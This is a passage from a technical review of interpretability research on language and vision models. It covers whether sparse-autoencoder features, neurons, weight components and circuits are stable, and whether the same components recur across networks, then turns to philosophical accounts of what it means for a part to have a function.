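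The researchers then trained an autoencoder on the feature directions of another autoencoder, to see whether features broke down further. A feature for Einstein broke down into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. This shows that the Einstein feature shares directions with more general ones, but not that the general ones are the right entries. Those three descriptions also fit Max Planck, and a reader looking for Einstein would still want to know what distinguishes the two.

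Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be broken down further. They conclude that training ever larger autoencoders is unlikely to produce such a set, and are unsure whether one exists. They advise trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

### Different lists from the same activations

Keeping the size fixed does not settle which features an autoencoder learns either. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initialization. Each feature has one vector that determines when it activates and another that gives its direction. They matched the features of the two autoencoders once using each kind of vector, choosing the pairs that made the vectors as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same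 partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

For an MLP in Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features per list, the two lists shared 42% of their features. For one in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per list, they shared only 30%. The threshold is not very strict, since a cosine of 0.7 allows two directions to differ by 46 degrees. Training nine autoencoders for the Pythia model still left about 35% of the features in a typical list without a counterpart in any of the other eight lists.

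Many of the unshared features were hard to interpret, but some were not. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of how well the label can be used to identify text that activates the feature. Its closest match in the other list had a similarity of only 0.10 and an unrelated label. Someone who trained only the second autoencoder would have had no reason to think this feature existed.

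Part of the instability comes from the type of autoencoder. Earlier researchers, using smaller lists and the original design with ReLU and a penalty on the total activation, found that over 90% of features were shared between lists for GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose also found this design more stable than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features and sets the rest to zero. The lists became more alike with longer training and less alike with more features.

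Paulo and Belrose defend such lists as useful ways of dividing up the activations, even if the listed features are not the ones the model "truly" uses. This defence works for many purposes. If a label predicts when its feature activates and what happens when someone changes that feature, the entry is correct even if another list lacks the feature.

A list of features works much less well for verifying a claim such as "this model will never lie", though some researchers hoped to do this by listing every feature in a model. If one list has no feature for deception, a list made from a different starting point might have one.

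### Circuits of neurons and circuits of features

In January 2026 Arora and colleagues tested whether SAE features really give smaller circuits than neurons, using Llama 3.1 8B and a task in subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers", for instance, the next word should be "like" and not "likes". The researchers measured the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms. They estimated how much each unit contributed to the gap, kept the units with the largest contributions as the circuit and replaced all other activations with their averages. The main measure is

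faithfulness = (gap with only the circuit − gap with everything replaced) / (gap in the full model − gap with everything replaced).

A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but replaces the circuit and keeps everything else. Suppose the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything replaced, 3.8 with only the circuit kept and 0.2 with only the rest kept. Faithfulness is then 0.95 and completeness 0.05, close to the ideal values of 1 and 0.

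About 200 MLP neurons gave nearly ideal values for both, and circuits of SAE features were no smaller. Arora and colleagues attribute the earlier preference for features to two choices in previous comparisons:

- **What counted as a neuron.** Earlier researchers had used the numbers in the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. No nonlinear function acts on these numbers one by one, so there is little reason for any of them to have a function of its own. Using the activations inside the MLP instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.
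- **How to estimate contributions.** The usual method averages gradients (measures of how sensitive the output is to each unit) over several steps between two inputs, and can be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which treats the nonlinear steps as linear for a given input and needs only one backward pass through the network. This closed the rest of the difference.

They also asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The procedure selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing any group except "state" altered the model's top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the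 state instead of its capital.

Circuits with the same number of units may not be equally easy to interpret, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. But neurons need no extra training and leave out none of the activations, whereas an SAE circuit may have to include the part that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which nobody can label. Given this result, anyone who proposes a new kind of feature has to show that it improves on the network's existing neurons.

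### Splitting the weights

SAE features describe activations, which are the results of a computation. Parameter decomposition instead splits up the weights that carry out the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, which they call subcomponents:

*W* ≈ Σ *u*(*c*) *v*(*c*)ᵀ.

Part *c* measures how much of the direction *v*(*c*) its input contains and outputs *u*(*c*) multiplied by that amount. Take *v* = (1, 3) and *u* = (2, 1). The part is then a weight matrix with rows (2, 6) and (1, 3). For the input (1, 0), the amount is 1 and the output is (2, 1). For (3, −1), the amount is 3 − 3 = 0 and the part contributes nothing. A part can therefore be irrelevant on most inputs even though its weights never change.

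There are countless ways to write a matrix as such a sum, so the training has to select a useful one:

1. A second network estimates how important each part is for each token, as a number *g* from 0 to 1.
2. Training turns the unimportant parts down. Each part keeps a share *m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *r* of its normal strength, where *r* is between 0 and 1. A part with *g* = 1 always keeps its full strength, while a part with *g* = 0 can have any strength from none to full.
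3. The model's predictions must stay nearly the same, both when *r* is random and when an adversarial program chooses *r* to do as much damage as possible.
4. Further penalties keep the number of important parts per token low and discourage parts that are important too often. Another penalty makes the parts add up to the original weights.

The adversary is meant to prevent feature splitting. Suppose training divided one general mechanism into ten narrow copies and marked only one copy as important on each input. The adversary could also turn on the other nine, which would make the output far too large. In an SAE, the unused copies stay off, so training doesn't penalize splitting.

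Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 parts for its 24 MLP and attention matrices, but only about 10,000 ended up in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. When they repeated the training with half, twice and four times as many parts available, the number in use, counted somewhat differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what an MLP does, used nearly all their available features, however many there were.

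The simplified model loses some accuracy. When the researchers gave the unimportant parts random strengths, it predicted text about as well as the original model had after 27% of its training. When they removed those parts completely, the figure fell to between 8% and 12%, depending on the cutoff for importance. These results come from simplifying every layer at once, whereas the 10% for GPT-4 came from replacing a single layer, but the comparison is rough because the models differ so much in size.

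### What the parts of the weights do

The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label the 10,000 most frequently active parts in about eight words each. For each part, the model received up to 30 passages in which the part was important, with 20 tokens of context on each side, and statistics on the input and output tokens. In a test where a judge model had to spot the passage that did not belong with the others, the parts did about as well as ordinary transcoder features, as long as the researchers ignored cases of low importance.

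Some parts have clear functions, such as responding to "and", "or" and "but". Others are less clear. For example, one part in the first layer activates on women's names and other text about women, but also in a range of other contexts, especially scientific ones. The automatic labels also have the usual faults, such as omitting that two parts in an attention layer respond mainly to tokens near the start of a text.

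One attention head in the model's second layer looks like an ordinary previous-token head, but an entry for it alone would describe only part of a mechanism that runs across the layer. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a pair of parts, one in the query weights and one in the key weights, produces attention to recent tokens in several of the layer's heads. Removing the query part greatly reduced this attention in every head that had much of it, while removing any other query part had no clear effect. Separate entries for the heads would still be useful, though, because the heads seem to copy different information from those tokens.

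The method also showed that a small, understandable circuit can give quite different probabilities from the full model. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the parts behind this prediction. When they simply removed everything that seemed unnecessary, six parts remained in two understandable pathways: one carries information that the subject is female, and the other uses the verb to predict a pronoun. These six parts alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895.

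But when the adversary set the strengths of the parts outside the circuit, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit of 150 parts withstood this test, keeping the probability at 0.443. The six parts are enough to produce the word, but they do not include the parts that suppress competing predictions.

Bushnaq and colleagues think that the same problem affects much of the published work on circuits. Arora and colleagues' completeness measure offers some protection because it checks that little of the ability remains without the circuit, but it does not test what happens when the rest of the network is in an unusual state. It is unclear how demanding the test should be, since an adversary with enough freedom could combine tiny, harmless effects into a large one. Even the main decomposition fails badly against a stronger adversary. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions rises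 from 0.83 after 20 rounds of adversarial adjustment to 40 after 320.

The list of parts is also not unique. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the decomposition from five random starting points and matched each part with the most similar part from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the output directions and 0.52 for the input directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored between 0.61 and 0.81. The number of parts is stable when the decomposition has room for more of them, but the parts vary between runs more than ordinary transcoder features do. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, and they care more about whether a decomposition reflects the real computation than about whether it is the only one.

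The method also needs a large network to estimate importance. Judging by the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, that network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to describe. The benefit is that an entry points to weights that someone can edit. The researchers changed the output direction of one part that is active at the start of emoticons, so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but they had picked an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects.

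### Connections that should not be there

Whatever the entries are, a catalogue should also record how they connect. An obvious way to measure a connection is to compare the direction that one component adds to the residual stream with the direction that another reads from it:

connection(*i* → *j*) = *output*(*i*) · *input*(*j*).

Reading connections directly from the weights requires no text, and the results apply to every possible input. But *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) shows that some of the largest connections do nothing useful.

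The model has one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 numbers. The direct connections from each current token to each possible next token form a table with about 16.8 million entries (4,096 × 4,096). Only about 2.1 million weights determine this table, so training cannot set each entry independently. Strengthening one useful connection also changes others that use similar directions. Interference weights are the connections that result from this overlap and are useless or harmful.

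In one example, the model has to complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN", and the correct next token is "E". The strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. It remains because other parts of the model nearly always outweigh it.

To find such cases, Turner and colleagues measured two things about each connection. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises, on average, when they remove it, so harmful connections have negative helpfulness. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a connection of strength *w* from a current token to a possible next token, it is

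effectiveness = ½ × *w*² × average of *s* × *p*(1 − *p*),

where *s* is 1 if the current token is present and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the probability of the next token. Suppose the current token makes up one token in 1,000. A connection of strength 2 to a next token with *p* = 0.5 has an effectiveness of 0.0005. A connection twice as strong, to a token with *p* = 0.0001, has an effectiveness of about 0.0000008. The stronger connection matters about 600 times less, because the token it promotes is almost never a plausible choice.

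Sorting the connections from "IN" by effectiveness removed "utions" from the top and moved "E" up to second place, behind "T". The raw strengths are sometimes fine. For example, a feature for Chinese text had its strongest connections to pieces of Chinese characters. But a feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages had its strongest connections to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved the Arabic connections down but left some harmful connections mixed in with helpful ones.

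This affects any entry that describes a component's effect by listing the tokens it promotes most, as on Neuronpedia, because such a list comes from these connections. The odd tokens listed for the Llama feature in layer 11 might reflect effects through later layers, but they might also be interference. Switching to parts of the weights would not avoid the problem, since Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between those. An entry should therefore report which connections change the model's predictions on real text. But a connection that is harmless on ordinary text could still matter on an input so unusual that other connections don't outweigh it.

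Filtering out interference would shorten the catalogue, but not enough. This tiny model has 331 million connections between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70%, and the loss rose by only about 0.01. But in a random sample, nearly half the connections were at least slightly helpful on average. They estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would require about 2.4% of the connections, which is still some 8 million for a model with 2.9 million weights. They suspect the remedy is a better choice of units rather than a better filter, and suggest, for example, describing tokens by language or part of speech instead of one at a time.

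### The candidates compared

| Entry | How researchers find it | Is the list unique? | What it covers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | The architecture provides it | Yes, for a given network | The MLP layers of a transformer | No extra training, but hundreds of thousands of labels, and one fact may involve many neurons |
| Attention head | The architecture provides it | Yes, for a given network | The attention layers | No extra training and few labels, but one mechanism may run across several heads |
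| SAE feature | Train an autoencoder on activations | No; it changes with the list's size, the type of autoencoder and the random start | Activations at one place in the network, apart from the reconstruction error | A training run for each place, and up to millions of labels |
| Weight component | Train a decomposition of the weights | No; the number of parts is fairly stable, but the parts differ between runs | MLP and attention weights together | A second network that can be larger than the first; so far tested on small language models |
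| Circuit | Choose a task, estimate each unit's contribution and keep the largest | No; it depends on the units, the cut-off and how researchers ablate the rest | One task, or even one prompt | Little computation per task when using gradients, but a new search and interpretation for every task |

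## Do the same parts recur in different networks?

A catalogue of one network helps readers with another only if the same components recur there and readers can recognise them by what they do rather than by their number. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so neuron 379 in one network has no special relation to neuron 379 in another.

"Universality" can mean at least three different things:

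- **The same features.** Two networks both have a component for the same property, such as a curve at a particular angle.
- **The same circuits.** Both networks also compute that property in the same way, from the same kinds of earlier components.
- **The same families, with different members.** Both networks have curve detectors, for instance, but for different angles.

Two networks could share features without sharing circuits. For example, both might detect curves, one by joining short lines and the other by using texture. If networks shared families of parts but not always the same members, a catalogue could still describe each family once, though readers would have to find out which members their own network has.

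### Matching neurons between image networks

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers ran the same images through all four and computed the correlation between each neuron in one network and every neuron in the same layer of another.

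They paired the neurons in two ways. The first gave each neuron its best match, even if several neurons shared a partner. The second required every neuron to have its own partner. Suppose one network has six neurons for faces and another has five. All six can find a good match if they can share partners, but if they can't, one may be paired with a neuron that has nothing to do with faces.

Even when neurons could share partners, the best correlations in the first layer ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some neurons had almost perfect counterparts and others had none. The average match was best in the first layer and worst in the fourth of the five convolutional layers.

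A neuron without a counterpart may still carry information that the other network has. For example, one network could measure how brightness changes from left to right and from top to bottom, while another measures it along the two diagonals. Each pair of measurements can be calculated from the other, but no neuron in one network closely matches a neuron in the other. Li and colleagues found signs that groups of neurons in different networks span the same subspace even though the individual neurons represent different directions.

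*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) searched for matches among eight much more varied models, including classifiers, a model trained with captions and image generators. Two neurons counted as a match if each was among the other's five most correlated neurons. A typical search found around 50 shared concepts, such as contours, shading, heads and hands. To test what the matched neurons do, the researchers recorded one model's activations for a photograph of a dog, then adjusted the input of a generator trained on cats until its matched neurons had similar activations. The generator produced a cat in the dog's pose.

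Fifty concepts is not many for models with thousands of neurons. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that compared 162 models without matching their neurons. For each model, the researchers measured how similarly it represented every pair of 22,248 photographs and summarised these similarities with 50 dimensions. They then scored how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The highest score was 0.54. Repeating the analysis on a single model typically gave an agreement of only 0.84, so the best dimensions reached about two-thirds of the realistic maximum.

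People found the recurring dimensions much easier to understand. They saw no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions but in only 4% of the most universal ones. But the model-specific dimensions accounted for just as much of a model's similarities between images as the recurring ones. A catalogue of only the recurring dimensions would be easier to write but would leave out a large part of each network.

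### How many of GPT-2's neurons recur?

Gurnee and colleagues looked for recurring neurons in five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and found each neuron's most correlated counterpart in each of the other four. With tens of thousands of candidates, some will correlate fairly well by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer, and subtracted the result:

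excess correlation = average of (best match − best match after mixing),

where the average covers the four other models. If a neuron's best matches average 0.85 and its matches after mixing average 0.25, its excess correlation is 0.60. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if this figure was above 0.5.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (1.3%) passed the threshold, compared with about 1.3% in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. These percentages depend heavily on the threshold, which Gurnee and colleagues say has no principled value. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of GPT-2 small models in a similar way. About 5.7% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.5, compared with 11.3% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6.

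Even 11% is low for models that differ only in their starting weights. Gurnee and colleagues took their result as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for describing most of what a network does. But a neuron can have one clear function without having a close match in another network. For example, Cammarata's neuron for many kinds of car and a larger network's separate neurons for each kind are all easy to label, but they would match poorly.

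Nandan and colleagues also found that removing the universal neurons changed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing non-universal ones. The paper describes the comparison group in one place as controls and in another as all the non-universal neurons. If the second description is right, about 95% of the neurons hardly affect the predictions, which would be very surprising.

### The families that GPT-2 models share

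Gurnee and colleagues' input-based families come from these universal neurons, and some are concentrated in particular layers.

| Family | What activates the neuron | Where it is most common | Example or detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token | One word or part of a word | First two layers | Often several near-duplicates, which may differ in how they respond to capitals or a preceding space |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | A subclass of the single-token neurons | Found for 18 of the 26 letters |
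| Previous-token | A particular kind of token just before the current one | Layers 4 to 6 | A neuron that activates after a comma |
| Position | The token's place in the text, whatever the token is | Layers 0 to 2 | Various patterns of rising and falling with position |
| Syntax | A grammatical property | Throughout the network | Negation, plurals, verb forms |
| Topic | A subject or type of text | Not localised in the study | Medicine; places in Canada, Japan or Latin America |

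The evidence that models share the families based on output is stronger than the evidence that they share individual neurons. Gurnee and colleagues counted these families across all the neurons in each model, without requiring individual neurons to match. In all five GPT-2 medium models, prediction neurons become more common after about the halfway point, and suppression neurons outnumber them near the very end. Five Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, showed largely the same pattern.

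Two of the rarer families depend on details of the transformer. Entropy neurons adjust the model's confidence. Gurnee and colleagues found the first one because it had unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on the token scores. Before the model computes these scores, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its spread. An entropy neuron adds a large vector that barely affects the scores directly but increases the spread, so the division shrinks everything else. For example, if two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. If the normalisation halves the scores, the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27, so the model is less confident but the tokens stay in the same order.

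A second neuron, which adds a vector in nearly the opposite direction, made the model more certain. GPT-2 small has an even clearer pair. Gurnee and colleagues established these effects by fixing the neurons' activations at chosen values. An entropy neuron's activation sometimes had the reverse effect, so the full mechanism may be more complicated.

Attention-deactivation neurons work because a head's attention must add up to 1. For the median head in GPT-2 medium, the vector it copies from the first token is about 19 times shorter than the average for other tokens. If a neuron makes the head give 90% of its attention to the first token, the other tokens contribute only a tenth of what they otherwise would. Neuron 3594 in layer 4 has this effect on head 5.0. When the researchers removed the neuron's positive activation from the head's input, the head attended less to the first token and its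 output grew.

### Larger models share more neurons, but a smaller fraction

Gurnee and colleagues wondered whether universal neurons become rarer as models grow. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, addressed this with language models of up to 30 billion parameters, matching neurons between separately developed families such as Pythia and OPT. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most correlated neuron. The number of matches followed

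matches = *c* × (number of neurons)^α,

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, going from 40,000 neurons to 2 million, a 50-fold increase, gives about 10 times as many matches. The share of neurons with a match therefore falls to about a fifth of what it was. Image models followed a similar rule, while untrained networks had very few matches and no trend.

This suggests that a catalogue of shared neurons would keep getting longer while covering a smaller share of each new model. The shared neurons also become more specialised. In larger Pythia models, more of these neurons' strongest activations occur on code and mathematics, even though all Pythia models were trained on the same data.

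Dravid and colleagues used a neuron in Pythia-6.9B that had a match in OPT to pick JavaScript functions from a mixture of programming languages, and its F1 score was 0.98 out of 1. A neuron without a match, which also activated on JavaScript, scored only 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for random selection. This is just one pair of neurons, but it illustrates why recurrence is a useful way to find good catalogue entries.

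Dravid and colleagues describe the unmatched neurons as a growing polysemantic background, which seems to conflict with Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function. The two measurements are hard to compare because, for language models, Dravid and colleagues tested whether a neuron directly affects the scores of only a few tokens. An early neuron with one clear function could fail that test because its effects pass through later layers.

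### The same repertoire, but different choices

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) studied small networks trained on group operations. A group is a set of items with a rule for combining any two into a third, such as the hours on a clock face with addition. The mathematics of groups gives a complete list of features a network could use, so the researchers could check which ones each network learned.

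Take a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6. The network has to add 3 and 5, which gives 8, or 1 on this clock. By Chughtai and colleagues' account, a network can solve such problems by giving each possible answer *c* the score

score(*c*) = cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/7),

where *a* and *b* are the inputs and *k* is a frequency of 1, 2 or 3. The score is highest when *c* is the correct answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

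| Frequencies used | 0 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 0.62 | **1** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| *k* = 2 | −0.22 | **1** | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Both | 0.40 | **2** | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer, and using both increases that answer's lead over the runner-up from 0.38 to 1.60. A network that uses *k* = 1 has to represent cos(2π*a*/7), while one that uses *k* = 2 has to represent cos(4π*a*/7). Over the seven possible values of *a*, their correlation is exactly zero. Matching neurons by correlation would therefore suggest that the networks have nothing in common, even though they use the same formula.

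The real networks behaved much like this. Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, including addition on a 113-hour clock, where there are 56 frequencies to choose from. They found the same general algorithm throughout, but the choice of features varied with the random start. They looked most closely at the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, for which there are six useful features. Across 50 networks, two were the most common, three were less common and one never appeared. Simpler features tended to appear more often, but not reliably enough to predict what a given network would learn.

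Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality. Strong universality would mean that similarly trained networks learn the same specific features and circuits. Weak universality might be enough for a catalogue. Some networks would have no component matching the entry for "frequency 2", but a list of all the frequencies would cover every network. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that a similar "periodic table" might exist for realistic tasks, but nobody has a mathematical theory that gives the complete list for photographs or English text.

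### Features and heads in other language models

SAE features are harder to compare between models, since even two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different sets of features. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) therefore tested whether matched features have similar relations to one another. They paired features by the correlation of their activations, dropped pairs that seemed to be about punctuation or shared no top token, and compared the geometry of the remaining pairs. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the similarity score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairing.

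This shows that the models arrange some features alike, but typically only about 20% of the pairs remained after filtering. A second measure, based on the distances between features, gave 0.195 for the same two layers, compared with almost zero for random pairing. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* takes a more direct approach by training one autoencoder on several image models at once. The autoencoder finds shared concepts, from colours and textures to objects, although learning a single list of concepts for all the models encourages it to find shared ones.

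Whether the same attention heads recur in different networks depends on how researchers define a match. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) lists five ways in which heads in two models can correspond: what they do, where they are, when they develop during training, how they interact with other components, and how they are arranged in the weights. Trott examined previous-token heads in nine training runs of each of four Pythia sizes. In nearly all the runs, strong attention to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The heads' positions varied much more than this timing, especially between model sizes.

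Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tried to match every head, not just those of a known type. They trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 small architectures and compared the heads' attention patterns on 100 prompts. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity between a head and its best match was close to 1.0 in the first layer, but only about 0.70 in the fifth. The 0.70 figure is hard to interpret because heads with quite different functions can still have similar attention patterns, such as attending to the first token. Longer prompts lowered the similarity further.

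Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream varied less between copies than the heads did. This may explain why Lan and colleagues saw the most similar features in middle layers, where heads match worst. Different sets of heads could produce nearly the same information. If so, a catalogue of what the residual stream contains would transfer better between networks than a catalogue of the heads that produce it.

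The training method also affects how consistently parts recur. Switching to an optimiser that handles weight decay (a pressure towards smaller weights) differently made heads in the deeper models much more consistent, but barely changed how well the models predicted text. Two laboratories could therefore build equally good models whose parts match to different degrees.

Papers that describe heads as "universal" can mean different things. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word for heads that matter for many tasks. It found such heads in similar early positions in all the Llama models and two of the Qwen models it tested, and removing them often made a model's output repetitive. Ma and colleagues use "universality" for the finding that only a small proportion of heads matter for each cognitive function in every model they examined. This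 similarity in proportion does not show that the "mathematics" heads in two models do the same thing.

### When is a family a natural kind?

Jade is a useful category for jewellers, but it includes two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemistry, so two pieces of jade may differ in density. On one influential account in philosophy, a natural kind is a category whose members share many properties because a common cause produces those properties together. The shared cause makes it reasonable to study a few samples of a mineral and draw conclusions about the rest.

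The same distinction applies to families of components. Members of a natural kind should share properties beyond the one researchers used to group them, while members of a family that is only a convenience need not. Induction heads do well by this standard. Researchers identify them by what they do, but Trott notes that they also tend to form at similar points in training, work together with previous-token heads and occupy similar relative positions. Topic neurons do worse, because a neuron for medicine and a neuron for Canada both respond to a subject, but little else about one can be inferred from the other.

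Architecture is a plausible reason why some families of neurons share properties across networks. Entropy neurons work through layer normalisation, and attention-deactivation neurons depend on attention weights adding up to 1. Studying transformers that lack one of these features would be a good test, because neurons that work through the missing feature should be absent.

Data is the more likely reason that edge and curve detectors recur, since edges and curves occur in almost every photograph. *On the Universality of Neural Encodings in CNNs* found that networks of one type learned much the same weight structure across a range of layers when trained on different collections of natural images. This suggests that the structure comes from something natural images share, not from a peculiarity of ImageNet.

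Dravid and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which assumes that a few features are very useful for prediction and a long tail of others is less so, with the usefulness of the *r*th most useful feature proportional to *r*^(−β). In a network with limited room, only the most useful features get their own clean neurons. The number of such neurons then grows with the total number of neurons to the power 1/β, so the measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2. Networks trained on similar data would share these neurons because the same features would be most useful in each. The model also predicts that shared neurons become more selective as networks grow, which the researchers then observed. However, they assumed the ranking of features without measuring it.

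Mahner and colleagues' results seem to count against any such explanation, since differences in architecture, training objective, data and size did not account for which dimensions were universal. But all the trained models learned from images of the same visual world, and comparing them cannot reveal the effect of something they all share. The untrained network scored near the bottom of the scale, so at least some training is necessary.

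The case for natural kinds is strongest in the early layers of vision networks. Edge, colour-contrast and curve detectors recur there, partly because of the training images and partly because of the sliding-window architecture. There is less evidence that the same circuits always produce these detectors, because researchers have traced the wiring in only a few networks. Families of attention heads defined by an operation, such as previous-token, induction and successor heads, recur across many models, but a given head often has no close counterpart in another model. For most other components, including middle-layer neurons and most SAE features, there is evidence of some overlap and some shared families, but not of a common list of parts.

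### How long does an entry stay correct?

Even a correct entry may go out of date if developers train the network further. Nandan and colleagues tracked universal neurons in GPT-2 small at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through training. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one of these points were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers and lower in the early middle layers.

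This is encouraging, but "still universal" means only that a neuron still has a counterpart in another model. The two neurons would still count as universal if both had come to respond to something new. A neuron's original label can also become incomplete if the neuron gains functions while keeping its original one, like Cammarata's "iy" neuron.

Continued training on the same kind of text also doesn't show what happens during fine-tuning, when developers train a finished model on much narrower material, for instance to make it follow instructions. Lan and colleagues compared Llama 3-8B-Instruct with Llama 3.1-8B and kept only 7% of the feature pairs after filtering, with a similarity of 0.3. But the models also came from different releases and had autoencoders of different types and sizes, so the difference can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone. Dravid and colleagues leave open how fine-tuning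 affects shared neurons.

Checking a catalogue entry after fine-tuning should be easier than finding its counterpart in an unrelated model, because the fine-tuned copy normally keeps the original numbering. Researchers can run the same text through both versions and correlate each neuron's activations in one with its activations in the other. A correlation near 1 would support keeping the description of what activates the neuron, at least for that kind of text. They can also check whether the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream has changed. Neither test would confirm the neuron's effect on the output, because fine-tuning may have changed the later components that use it. For example, a neuron that detects requests for dangerous information could respond exactly as before, while the attention heads that used its signal to produce a refusal no longer do so.

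## In what sense does a learned part have a function?

Fine-tuning might not change a neuron that detects dangerous requests, but might stop the attention heads from using its signal to produce refusals. Whether the neuron still has the function of triggering refusals depends on the account of function. On a causal-role account it doesn't, because it no longer contributes to them. On a selected-effect account it may, because triggering refusals may be the reason training kept the neuron. On a design account, the answer depends on whether the developers still want refusals.

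Philosophers worked out these accounts mostly for organs and tools. Their standard example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a sound. Nearly everyone agrees that pumping is a function of the heart and that making a sound isn't. The accounts differ over why, and over whether a heart that can't pump still has its function.

### Causal role

Philosophers once widely assumed that stating a part's function explains why the part is there. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejected this. Circulation can't explain why an animal has a heart, since an artificial pump would also circulate the blood. According to Cummins, functions explain how the system that contains the part is able to do something. Slightly simplified, the definition is:

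part *x* has the function of doing *F* in system *s*, relative to an analysis *A* of how *s* does *G*, if *x* can do *F* in *s*, and *A* correctly explains how *s* does *G* partly by citing that ability.

For the heart, *F* is pumping and *G* is carrying food, oxygen and waste around the body. Cummins also gives the example of an assembly line, which can make a complicated product because its workers and machines each do a simpler task in a certain order. In a circuit diagram, a symbol stands for any physical object with a certain capacity, and the lines show how the objects work together.

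The definition by itself allows making sound to count as a function of the heart. Cummins imagines someone analysing "circulatory noise", to which each part of the circulatory system adds its own sound and the heart adds the throbbing. This analysis is true but hardly explains anything. In Cummins's view, an analysis is more worthwhile when the parts' abilities are simpler than the system's and different in kind, and when the parts are organised in a more complex way. Explaining a noise by smaller noises does badly on all three criteria. Cummins accepts that this is a matter of degree, and that "noise-maker" could be a proper function of the heart in a psychological analysis that relied on its regular thumps.

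A heart too diseased to pump is harder for the definition to handle. The definition requires that *x* be able to do *F*, so such a heart no longer has the function of pumping and can't count as malfunctioning when it doesn't pump.

### Selected effects

Larry Wright's account from the 1970s keeps the idea that a function explains why something is there. On this account, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, the function of X is Z if X's presence results in Z and X is there because it does Z. For example, animals have hearts because hearts pump, not because hearts make a sound.

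The formula also has trouble with malfunction, since a heart that can't pump doesn't produce any pumping. It also counts too many effects as functions. If someone grips an electrified pole and the current prevents them from letting go, their hand stays there because it conducts the current. Conducting the current would then be the function of the grip. Wright later added that the effect must be beneficial.

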